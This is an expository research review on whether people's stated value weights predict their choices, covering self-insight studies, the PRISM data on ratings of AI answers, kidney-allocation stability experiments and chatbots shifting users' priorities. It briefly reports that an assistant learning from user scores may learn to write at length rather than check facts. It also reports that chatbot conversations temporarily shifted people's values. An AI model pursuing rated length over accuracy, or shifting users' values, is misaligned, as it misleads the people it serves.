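Ratings could also fail to predict behaviour because people don't know what drives their decisions. Researchers study this by comparing the weights people report with the weights inferred from their judgments. How closely they match is called self-insight. A researcher might describe 40 alarms that vary independently in safety, privacy and family closeness, and have the woman rate how much she would like each one. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings. She then divides 100 points among the three values, and the researcher compares her points with the regression weights.

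Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed early work of this kind in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971). People tended to overstate how much they relied on minor factors and understate how much they relied on a few major ones. The woman might report weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 when her ratings imply 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

The apparent size of the mismatch depends partly on how the weights are calculated. If the regression coefficients are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Some researchers square the coefficients first, because squares add up to the share of variation explained, which gives 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. A woman who reported 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 would appear to have perfect insight under the first method but to exaggerate the minor factor under the second. The range problem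 affects both methods, since her ratings will imply a low weight for privacy if the 40 alarms hardly differ in it.

A mismatch between reported and inferred weights may also do less harm than it seems to. If the three attributes vary independently and by the same amount, totals from the reported weights (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25) have a correlation of 0.93 with totals from the inferred weights (0.60, 0.30 and 0.10). By the same formula as before, the two profiles would pick the same alarm in about 88% of random pairs. They can disagree when values conflict. For example, if one alarm scores 0.5 higher than another on safety but 0.4 lower on both privacy and family closeness, its total is 0.04 lower with the reported weights and 0.14 higher with the inferred ones. Self-insight therefore matters most when values conflict, which is also when someone would want a weight profile.

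In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson criticised self-reports more broadly. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and explain them with plausible theories about what usually causes such behaviour. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical, and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

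The stockings experiment is an extreme case, because there was no good reason to prefer any pair and people don't think they care about position. The woman does have beliefs about what privacy means to her, and she may have weighed it deliberately. The argument is a better reason to distrust people's explanations of why they picked the first alarm on a list than to discard their value ratings. But it does mean that sincerity and confidence aren't evidence that a rating is accurate.

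Some of people's apparent lack of insight into their own weights may come from how researchers ask about them. In *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty asked people to pick out their own weights from a set that also contained other people's. Participants did this considerably more often than guessing would explain, which suggests they had some insight.

Recognising a profile is easier than producing one. To state her weights, the woman has to turn a sense that privacy matters a great deal into a number, keep all the numbers on one scale and make them add up to 100. She can recognise her profile just by noticing that those with hardly any weight on privacy can't be hers. Recognising it therefore doesn't prove that she knows the exact weights. If only one profile in the set puts privacy first, she can find it by knowing that privacy is her top priority,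 and she might accept a weight of 0.45 as readily as one of 0.60.

Another possible advantage of inferring weights from a person's judgments is that a linear model using those weights can judge better than the person, because it applies them every time, without tiredness or distraction. *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) pooled results on 249 judgment tasks from 86 articles and examined when replacing judges with such models improves accuracy. Most of these tasks had a correct answer to compare with, such as what later happened to a patient. The question of whether the woman should have a camera at home has no such answer, so when she departs from her inferred weights, she may have made a slip or thought of something the model left out.

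An assistant could infer a user's profile from a few dozen practice choices, then check it by asking her to pick out her own from among two or three others, such as the average profile and one from a person of similar age. The others are needed because people readily accept a flattering description as their own if it's the only one they see. If she picks the average profile, her inferred weights may be mostly noise. Listing a few decisions that each profile leads to would help, since she can probably judge whether she would turn down a camera more easily than whether her privacy weight is 0.45.

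## Whether stated priorities predict what people want from AI systems

People tell AI assistants what they want through settings pages and custom instructions, usually in broad terms such as "accurate" or "creative". They also show what they want whenever they prefer one answer to another. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares the two in PRISM, whose 1,396 participants rated seven attributes of AI answers on sliders, then held a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 scored answers. The researchers compared answers within a conversation, so a generous rater or an easy question can't distort the result.

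If the sliders worked as weights, people who put factuality above the other attributes would reward factual answers more than other people do. The researchers therefore let the effect of each attribute on the score depend on the person's priority for it:

effect of attribute k on person i's scores = βₖ + γₖ · Sᵢₖ

Here S is the person's slider rating for the attribute, minus the mean of their seven ratings and divided by the standard deviation of those ratings. β is the effect for someone who rates the attribute at their own average. γ is how many points the effect increases for each one-unit increase in S. If γ is 0, the slider ratings don't predict what people reward.

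### Three ways of measuring an attribute

To estimate γ, the researchers also needed to measure how factual, helpful or safe each answer was, just as a weighted sum needs scores for each action. They measured this in three ways.

The text measures are simple calculations on the words of an answer. For factuality, a program counted numbers and capitalised words, and for safety it counted cautionary phrases such as "consult a".

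The fitted combinations also use only the text, but each draws on 12 features, including length and formatting. After each conversation, participants rated the answer they liked best on the same seven attributes. The researchers weighted each feature by how well it predicted those ratings.

The third measure relies on other people's perceptions of the model that wrote the answer. The researchers averaged the attribute ratings that half of the participants gave each model, then used those averages to explain the other half's scores. Every answer from the same model therefore gets the same factuality rating.

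The table gives γ for each attribute when all three measures are in the analysis together.

| Attribute | Text measure | γ, text measure | γ, fitted combination | γ, others' perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Creativity | Varied vocabulary | -0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Fluency | Few defects, such as breaking off mid-sentence | -0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
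| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | -0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | Phrases such as "some people argue" | -0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Safety | Cautionary phrases | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the user's message | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Mean | | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Most of the text measures miss what people mean by the attribute. Participants saw answers with more numbers and names as hardly more factual (a standardised association of 0.01), and they did not see answers with cautionary phrases as safer (-0.01). With these measures alone, the researchers would have concluded that people's stated priorities are unrelated to what they reward. Similarly, if an assistant scored fall alarms on safety by counting how often the word "safe" appears on the box, the older woman's choices would seem unrelated to her safety weight, however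 closely she followed it.

Participants who gave an attribute higher priority gave somewhat higher scores to models that others considered strong on it, a link that did not appear with the text measures. This could reflect general quality, because people usually found the same models factual, helpful and fluent (the seven sets of averages have a mean correlation of 0.92 across models). To check, the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, for example the priority for safety with perceived creativity. The mean γ was then -0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing when perceptions were the only measure. When they removed general quality from the perceptions, γ fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero.

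The evidence for the fitted combinations is weaker. Their mean of 0.33 does not differ reliably from either of the other two, and they predicted new participants' perceptions poorly (correlations of 0.01 to 0.12). Perceptions may also have an advantage because averaging over many people removes random error, so the ordering of the three measures doesn't prove that people think in terms of perceived qualities rather than words on the screen. The size of the link is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for 0.85 ran from 0.15 to 1.13 when the researchers repeated the whole analysis on resampled participants.

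Whether an answer reflects the user's own values is the attribute closest to this report's subject, and it has the lowest γ for perceptions. This is probably because the measure averages participants' ratings, which hides differences between them. People largely agree about which models write fluently, but a model that reflects one participant's values may contradict another's.

Even a γ of 0.85 points is small compared with how much scores varied within a conversation. The highest and lowest scores typically differed by 52 points, and the standard deviation was roughly 24 points, so 0.85 points is less than 4% of a standard deviation.

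### The pull of answer length

Of the 12 text features, answer length had the strongest influence on scores, although none of the sliders covered it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher, after allowing for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Similarity to the user's message raised scores by 3.69 points and lists and headings by 1.93, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered them by 2.14. Cautionary phrases had almost no effect (0.05). The five features that the survey left out explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven designed to match it.

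Later in each conversation, participants compared pairs of answers from the same model. The longer answer still tended to score higher, which suggests that the effect of length isn't only due to good models writing longer answers, though it fell to 1.84 points. The answers were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words, and 12.9% of them stopped mid-sentence because of a length limit. People who use newer models, which often write several hundred words, may not want longer answers.

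Participants considered longer answers more factual and more balanced, and some of those answers probably were, because a longer answer has room for more facts. Someone who cares about factuality may therefore reasonably give longer answers higher scores without caring about length itself. An assistant that learns from such scores may learn to write at length instead of checking its facts.

People's relative priorities on the sliders did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their written comments did. Participants could write open feedback after each conversation, and the researchers used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. The rules identified 7% of participants as asking for shorter answers at least once, and 24% as asking for longer ones. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. The estimated length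 effect is 6.16 points lower for someone who makes such a request every time than for someone who never does. The average effect is 5.56 points, so length would no longer be an advantage with someone who always asks for shorter answers. This is an extrapolation, because hardly anyone complained that consistently. The link also appeared when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations.

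The rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader would have found, and about a quarter of what they flagged was wrong. More accurate coding might show a stronger link. An assistant could also ask whether its user wants short answers. Nobody has tested how well that would work in PRISM, because participants commented after reading several answers, and someone who has just read a rambling answer may know better what to ask for.

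### Reasons people give for preferring an answer

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often values explain people's preferences between AI answers. It used the PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics, where values should matter most. A language model labelled the reasons participants gave in their open-ended feedback. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factuality. A comment could contain several reasons.

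People mentioned values least often when the two answers expressed similar ones, but mentions did not keep rising as the differences grew. Yao and colleagues divided the pairs of answers into four equal groups by how much their values differed. The share of feedback mentioning values was 5.7% in the group with the smallest differences, then 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% in the groups with progressively larger ones.

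The 11.4% probably underestimates how often values played a part. The comments had a median of only 25 words, and people may leave out reasons that seem obvious to them. PRISM participants also rated how much each attribute had mattered in their choice, on a scale from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports an average of 67 for agreement with their values and 83 for helpfulness. The average for values covers all conversations but excludes people who answered "not applicable". It may also be too high, because asking people about values suggests to them that values should have mattered.

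Both figures at least show that people cared more about whether an answer was helpful. An assistant that inferred value weights from which answers its user liked would therefore mostly learn how well it writes. If a user who values tradition prefers a well-written answer that argues for breaking with it, the assistant could easily infer that the user doesn't value tradition.

### How much the sliders improve predictions

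A link between priorities and scores can be real but too weak to help with prediction. The researchers' pooled model correctly ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs of answers. The table shows how this figure changed when they added personal information or replaced the pooled model with a better one.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in correct pairs (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
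| Add sliders, using text features | -0.23 | -0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add sliders, using others' perceptions | +0.02 | -0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | -0.55 | -0.85 to -0.26 |
| Add reasons given in other conversations | -0.17 | -0.40 to 0.07 |
| Add feature weights inferred from the person's other scores | -0.02 | -0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 | -0.04 to 0.30 |
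| Add written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Use a better pooled model | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Extra information can make predictions worse because the model has to estimate how to use it. Seven sliders and a dozen text features can be combined in many ways, and some combinations will seem to matter in the training data only by chance. The model then applies these chance patterns to new people.

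Written feedback was the only personal information with an interval entirely above zero, and the researchers did not correct the intervals for testing 12 sources. Even if the gain is real, an assistant that used the feedback would order only one more pair correctly in about 770, or one in roughly every 128 conversations, since four answers make six pairs. The better pooled model orders one more pair correctly every 15 conversations. It consists of many small decision trees, so it can represent patterns that a weighted sum can't, such as extra length helping only up to a point.

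Observing people's other scores was not clearly better than asking them to set sliders. The researchers compared two kinds of information from those scores with three ways of using the sliders. The scores predicted reliably better in only one of the six comparisons, mainly because the sliders had made predictions worse there. ValuePilot's ratings improved predictions far more, but Luo and colleagues compared them with equal weights rather than a strong pooled model.

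### Why six conversations reveal so little about one person

People do seem to want different things, even though the inferred feature weights failed. The researchers split the effect of an answer's length on its score in each conversation into an average effect, a part that stays the same for one person and a part specific to the conversation. With scores in units of each person's own standard deviation, the average effect was 0.23, and the personal and conversation-specific parts each had a standard deviation of 0.17. If personal effects follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of people have an effect between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% have a negative one, which means they prefer shorter answers.

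Differences between people in the length effect should be useful, but the estimates for individuals were almost entirely noise. When the researchers randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the effect in each half, the correlation between the two estimates was only 0.018.

Both results can be true because showing that people differ takes less data per person than finding out where one person stands. People differ if each person's conversations resemble each other more than they resemble other people's, and a sample of 1,396 people is large enough to detect even a slight resemblance. An estimate for one person has to come from that person's six conversations, each with up to four scores, and those scores also depend on the facts in the answers, their tone and the participant's mood.

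The researchers confirmed this by simulating participants whose personal length effects varied by exactly the estimated amount and giving them the same conversations as the real participants. The statistical test detected the personal differences in all 50 simulated datasets. In a similar simulation, the estimates from the two halves correlated at just 0.044 on average.

The expected correlation between two separate estimates, each based on n conversations, is

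r = τ² / (τ² + v/n)

where τ² is the variance of the true effect between people and v is the variance of the error in an estimate from one conversation. Half of a participant's history is about three conversations, and setting r to 0.044 makes v about 65 times τ². All six conversations would then give an r of only 0.08. An assistant would need about 65 conversations for an r of 0.5 and 260 for an r of 0.8. A user who scored four answers to the same question every day would take over two months to reach the first figure. A more efficient method than the simple estimates in this test might need fewer, but a designer can't expect a usable profile after a week.

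The evidence for stable personal differences depends on the statistical model. Another method with fewer assumptions gave an interval for the variance of the length effect that included zero. Length is still the most convincing case because it showed the largest personal differences of the 12 features, and the written requests for shorter and longer answers also suggest that people differ on it.

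More data may help less than the calculation suggests. For PRISM-X (2026), Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that they found training a model on one person's preferences only marginally better than training it on everyone's. The same paper describes LiteraryTaste (2025), for which Chung and colleagues asked 60 readers about their reading preferences and then had each choose between the texts in 100 pairs of creative writing. The readers' stated preferences were of limited use for modelling their choices. A shortage of data is less likely to explain this result than the one in PRISM, because each reader made 100 choices, although 60 readers is a small sample.

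### Past choices against written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested how well an AI agent could choose between lotteries for people who had described what they wanted in their own words. The 267 American participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. With those choices still on the screen, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers checked how many the agent predicted correctly. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions, because one of the lotteries chosen by them or by an agent determined a real bonus.

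| What the agent received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Past choices beat written instructions by three percentage points, or about 0.4 of a choice in 13. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and the design partly favours choices because the later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones. Instructions might do better if the agent faced a new kind of decision. But participants could see a record of their choices while writing their instructions, which may have improved them, and ordinary users rarely have such a record.

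Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from questions that were difficult to decide or that tested for a well-known inconsistency. Choices from easy questions, where one lottery is obviously better, were not enough. In an invented example of the inconsistency, someone prefers a sure $20 to an 80% chance of $30, but also prefers a 20% chance of $30 to a 25% chance of $20. The second pair offers the same amounts with each chance divided by four, so under standard economic theory the preference should not change.

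Instructions were a poorer guide for people whose choices showed more of these inconsistencies. Each additional inconsistency lowered the agent's accuracy by 4.1 points when it used instructions and by 2.6 points when it used past choices. For people who showed none, the agent was about equally accurate with either. A rule like "take the higher average payout" is easy to write down, but a preference for certainty that disappears when both options are risky is much harder to describe.

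The agent did better with instructions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from a participant's choices than with the participant's own, so prose can convey most of the information in the choices. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the participants' own. But GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of choices correctly when it used Claude's instructions, so it had trouble writing good instructions rather than following them.

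People could not tell which method suited them. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, while the rest did equally well with both. Of the participants who did better with one method, 56% picked it when they had to choose, which is not reliably above chance. An assistant should therefore test both methods on a few held-out choices instead of letting the user decide.

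This experiment concerns risk preferences stated in prose, not value weights. Lotteries differ only in amounts and probabilities, so a well-chosen pair can reveal a lot about someone's attitude to risk. Two chatbot answers differ in dozens of ways, which helps explain why two choices were useful here but the PRISM researchers learned so little from six conversations. Options for a fall alarm probably differ in more ways than lotteries but fewer than chatbot answers. An assistant could offer the older woman practice cases as clear as a lottery, but only after someone has worked out how far each alarm serves her values.

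### Wanting advice and wanting an assistant to act

People also want different things from an AI system depending on its job. In the study by Park and colleagues, the most popular adviser used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision. It lost its lead when participants picked advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. Compared with the first part of the study, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the adviser that matched the participant's values in both its reasons and its decision. Participants never chose a course of action themselves, so these picks do not show how often people's own choices match the option their questionnaire favours.

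In the later tasks, participants could also turn down all three advisers. They did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, in 27% when it would draft a message to a friend for them to check, and in 38% when it would act for them. The comparison between advice and action is the most informative, because both questions were about the same six tasks. Participants sometimes refused to let an adviser act for them even when it was built to match their values in every respect.

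Participants with a clear priority between the competing values were more reluctant to accept a draft. Those in the third with the largest gaps between their scores on these values refused in 41% of cases, compared with 16% in the third with the smallest gaps. Weights should be most useful for people with clear priorities, but these people may be the least willing to let an AI system use their weights. However, the analysis was exploratory and the tasks were hypothetical. Participants also had to pick an adviser without seeing what it would write, so some may have refused because they did not trust its writing.

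### Explaining the weak link

A mismatch between the sliders and the measures of the answers explains part of the PRISM result. Most text measures matched participants' perceptions poorly, which is the most likely reason the average γ for text measures was 0. Other people's perceptions were a better measure, but they still improved predictions by only 0.02 points. These perceptions were averaged for each model, so they can't distinguish a model's good answers from its bad ones. A measure of how factual each answer seemed to the person scoring it might do better, but PRISM can't test this because participants rated the attributes only for the answer they liked best.

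Poor self-insight is harder to establish, because showing that people misjudge their own weights requires an accurate estimate of the weights behind their scores, and six conversations don't provide one. The requests for shorter and longer answers suggest that people have at least some insight into a feature they can see. Experience with AI did not seem to help, as the link between priorities and text measures was no stronger among people who used language models every week. In the lottery experiment, people may have lacked insight, or they may have known what they wanted but struggled to put it into words. The better results with AI-written instructions fit both explanations, because the AI worked from people's choices and not from their knowledge of their own preferences.

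The effect of length depended on context. It was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it grew with the length of the user's message. One slider rating can't reflect such changes. Yao and colleagues found a similar problem with the 21-item PVQ. Over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled it in and also ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations, such as conflicts over family duties. The order of a pair of values in the questionnaire results matched their order in these rankings about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from measurement error, because a language model had to translate participants' own value terms into Schwartz's ten values and the short PVQ is not very reliable for individuals.

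Weights inferred from a person's scores did not improve predictions because there was too little data. That is a poor explanation for why the sliders also failed, since participants filled them in directly and the model learned how to use them from over a thousand other people. More plausibly, people's priorities differ too little, or affect their scores too weakly, to change which of two answers they prefer. Participants scored answers from late-2023 models, and some of those answers broke off or repeated themselves. Nearly everyone will prefer a complete answer to a broken one, whatever their priorities.

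An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by controlling what the answers contain. Researchers could write pairs of answers that differ in one respect at a time, such as length or the number of errors, and have independent readers confirm that nothing else differs. Before seeing any answers, participants would rate broad attributes on sliders and also be asked directly whether they prefer short or long answers. Each participant would then judge about a hundred pairs on several topics, with some pairs repeated. If the direct questions predicted people's choices and the sliders did not, the sliders' broad wording would explain the failure. If neither predicted their choices, but people chose consistently on repeated pairs, poor self-insight would be the better explanation.

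## How stable weights are across time and situations

The older woman might choose the camera on Monday and the wearable alarm on Friday, although nothing about the devices or her life has changed. A fixed profile predicts the same choice on both days, so it must be wrong on one of them. The more often people switch like this, the less accurately any set of weights can predict their choices.

### How repeated answers limit prediction

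Suppose she answers 100 questions with two options each, answers them again a few weeks later, and gives the same answer to 85. Assume that she has an underlying preference on every question and that, each time she answers, there is the same chance e that she departs from it at random. Her two answers agree if both follow the preference or both depart from it, so the share of repeated answers is

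r = (1 - e)² + e²

When r is 0.85, e is about 0.08. Even a profile that always identified her preference would miss the 8% of answers that depart from it, so no profile can predict more than about 92%. The limit is above 85% because only one of two conflicting answers departs from the preference. For any r, it is

highest accuracy = 1/2 + √(2r - 1) / 2

This gives 97% if she repeats 95% of her answers and 85% if she repeats 75%.

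The limit is lower if her errors cluster on particular questions. Suppose she always answers 70 easy questions the same way, but finds the other 30 so close that she effectively chooses at random. She would still repeat about 85 answers (all 70 easy ones and half of the rest), but the best possible profile would predict only 85% correctly.

Random errors of this size explain little of the weak prediction in the earlier sections. A value rating that correlates at 0.3 with people's leanings predicts about 60% of choices between two equally popular options. If 8% of those choices were random departures from people's underlying preferences, the rating would correctly predict about 62% of those preferences, so removing all the noise would improve accuracy by only two percentage points.

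The calculation also assumes that her preferences stay the same. If she had changed her mind for good on 15 questions, her old profile could predict at most 85% of the new answers, but an updated one could predict all of them. The share of repeated answers is 85% in both cases.

### Repeated decisions about kidneys

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained and number of dependents, which take the place of value dimensions in the weighted sum. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and features to make these six harder to recognise.

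The two studies used different features. In each, three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three were meant to divide opinion, although only one of the three hard pairs in the first study clearly did. The table gives the main results. Its last three rows use random forests, a flexible type of prediction model.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 52 |
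| Patient features | 4 | 5 |
| Share of answers matching the person's usual one, easy pairs | 99% | 99% |
| The same share, hard pairs | 90% to 95% | 86% to 88% |
| Agreement between models of one person's separate sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Agreement between models of different people | 75% | 73% |
| Agreement between session models of a perfectly consistent rule | 88% | 89% |

The shares for the repeated pairs measure how often people give their usual answer, not how often they give the same answer twice. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). If departures from the usual answer are random, no method can predict that person's answers correctly more than 86% of the time. The limit is therefore lower on these hard pairs than in the example above.

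Carelessness probably doesn't explain the changes. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to alter it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, for example 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one pair. People switched between two patients more often when the patients' weighted totals were closer. On the hard pairs, the rank correlation between the gap in totals and stability was 0.54. The logistic model used earlier to infer weights predicts this pattern even if the weights never change, because it gives nearly even odds when two totals are close. This makes it harder for an assistant to learn a person's weights, because close choices are also the most informative about them.

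To find out whether the weights changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time. Models of a simulated participant who followed a strict rule without error agreed only 88% or 89% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to identify a rule precisely. The researchers took the gap between the real and simulated results as evidence that people change how they decide. But a real person with fixed weights who sometimes made random errors would also fall short of 88%. A better comparison would have added errors to the simulation at the rate seen on the repeated pairs.

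The small difference in agreement between one person on two days (80%) and two different people (73% to 75%) is also hard to interpret. The models used to compare different people were built from all of each person's sessions, so they were less noisy than the single-session models used to compare days. With equal amounts of data, different people would probably have agreed less.

Unstable answers did not prevent accurate prediction in this task. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) analysed what appears to be the same survey. Their best type of individual model predicted 92% and 90% of choices in the two datasets, and a single model for everyone did about as well (92% and 91%). Adding the stability of each participant's answers as an input to the single model changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. These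 accuracies may be somewhat too high, because a random split of the data would have put some repeated pairs in both the training and test sets.

### A larger study and what it can separate

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with eight patient features and up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Across these pairs, an average of 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer. Such differences were least common when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

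The researchers again fitted a model to each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (the rank correlation between time apart and agreement was -0.12). They then split participants at the median on two measures, how stable their answers were and how stable their models were. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both, and about 100 were stable on only one.

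People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, mostly by giving more weight to the one they already considered most important. In the group that was unstable on both measures, the importance of the features kept changing, and the total change rose with the number of sessions (a correlation of 0.74). But this total is a sum of squared changes between sessions, so it would rise even if the changes were pure noise. These participants also seemed to use many features at once. Random answers would look the same, because a model fitted to them gives small, accidental weights to every feature.

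Neural networks trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices, but that model did worse than the individual models in every group. This doesn't show that individual models are better in general, because Sheraz and colleagues found little difference between individual and shared models of the same type.

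Models also became less accurate as they aged. For networks trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies (if its logarithms are natural) that the error rate rose over the next 240 choices by roughly four percentage points for the most unstable group and two for the most stable one. The most unstable group's error rate started about ten points higher, so the initial difficulty of predicting its choices reduced accuracy more than the model's ageing did. The study lasted only days, however, and people's priorities may change more over a year, for instance after a fall or the death of a husband.

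Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who finished all five sessions to score each feature's influence on their decisions, rank the features and describe their strategy. Surprisingly, the scores from people with stable answers differed most from the features' inferred importance. These people relied on few features but said more mattered, much like people in older judgment studies who overstated minor factors. The difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and the rankings and descriptions showed no clear difference. Still, it would be risky for an assistant to trust a user's stated weights more just because the user chooses consistently.

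### Noise or a change of mind

When someone's choices change, an AI system could follow the earlier preference, the later one or some combination. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right option depends on why the choices changed. A person who starts to rely on fewer features may be tired of the task, in which case the earlier, more careful choices are a better guide. But people also form preferences by making decisions, so the later choices may reflect preferences they formed along the way.

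Counting how often the woman departs from her usual answer cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose she chooses between the camera (C) and the wearable alarm (W) twice in each of three sessions. Her answers could be either CC, CC, WW or CW, CC, WC, and both sequences contain two departures. The first looks like a change of mind because she is consistent within each session and switches once, while the second looks like noise because she contradicts herself within two sessions. Either sequence could occur by chance for one pair of options, but the same pattern over several pairs would be informative. It would still not show whether she had thought about the change or was in a different mood that day.

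If the changes are noise, the assistant should combine old and new answers using a method that tolerates errors. With an error rate of 8%, taking the majority of three answers to the same question reduces the chance of misreading her preference to about 2%. This makes the profile more accurate, but it can't remove the noise from her next answer. If those errors are slips she would regret, an assistant that follows her underlying preference would serve her better than one that copies them.

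If she has changed her mind after reflection, the assistant should instead give her recent choices more weight or discard the old ones. Otherwise her two old choices of the camera would outweigh her new choice of the wearable alarm. If she is still forming a view, the assistant should offer more practice cases and not yet decide for her. If she is indifferent, either device will do. Boerstler and colleagues point out that indifference doesn't make either choice acceptable when allocating kidneys, because the patients care who is chosen even if the person choosing between them does not.

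It is rarely possible to tell from choices alone which case applies, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. An assistant could show the woman both answers and ask what changed. If she says her neighbour's camera was hacked, the assistant has a reason to update the privacy weight or the camera's privacy score. If she can't remember choosing the wearable alarm, it has little reason to change anything.

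### Priorities after talking to a chatbot

Asking people for their reasons in conversation can change their answers. Rahman and colleagues used the three short forms of the PVQ described earlier to test whether talking with a language model shifts people's value priorities. They randomly assigned 200 US adults, 50 per group, to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed text written by AI.

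All participants read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After each one, they wrote advice and filled in one of the short forms. Participants outside the control group discussed only the second dilemma with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as thinking partners, without recommending a decision or advocating any values. Each conversation lasted until the participant had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The control group instead read a summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

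The outcome was a person's average score for openness to change and self-enhancement minus their average for conservation and self-transcendence. On the six-point scale, this difference rose by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini, which is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the increase came from self-enhancement. The centred score for concern for others fell mainly because people's average rating across all values rose, as they rated that concern only slightly lower than before, if at all.

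After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the chatbot groups no longer differed reliably from the control group. Their scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's had risen by 0.11. The effect was therefore short-lived, though it is unclear exactly when it ended. The study also can't show that the chatbots' words caused the effect, because the conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text and gave people more time to think. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, so an assistant could not use a favourable rating as a sign that it had not changed those priorities.

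A shift of this size could change a decision. Suppose a chatbot talks through a dilemma with someone who gives personal and social values equal priority, then measures their values and converts the centred scores into weights by exponentiating them. The average shifts in the experiment would move the balance from 50:50 to between 58:42 and 61:39. In the opening example, moving 0.075 of the total weight from safety to privacy was enough to make the camera and the wearable alarm tie.

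Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, eliciting them separately from it, or measuring them again later. For a lasting profile, the simplest choice seems to be a short form before the chat and a second one on another day to check it. A profile taken straight after the chat might better predict what someone does in the next few minutes, because the values people are thinking about influence their choices more. The experiment did not test this, and an assistant that stored such a profile would still be basing later decisions on a temporary state.

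### When the situation changes

Priorities can also differ between situations on the same day, as the PRISM results on answer length suggested. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people, mostly students, to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each of ten ethical attributes should be to a self-driving car's decisions. Participants rated the attributes for critical scenarios, where someone might die, and for ordinary ones. The ratings of four attributes differed clearly between the two types of scenario.

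| Attribute | Critical scenarios | Ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Whether the car obeys the law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |

Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights may have to change with the situation, and they propose a separate function for critical situations. Relevance ratings are a weak basis for this conclusion because, like importance ratings, they don't specify amounts. They can change even when the trade-off weights stay the same.

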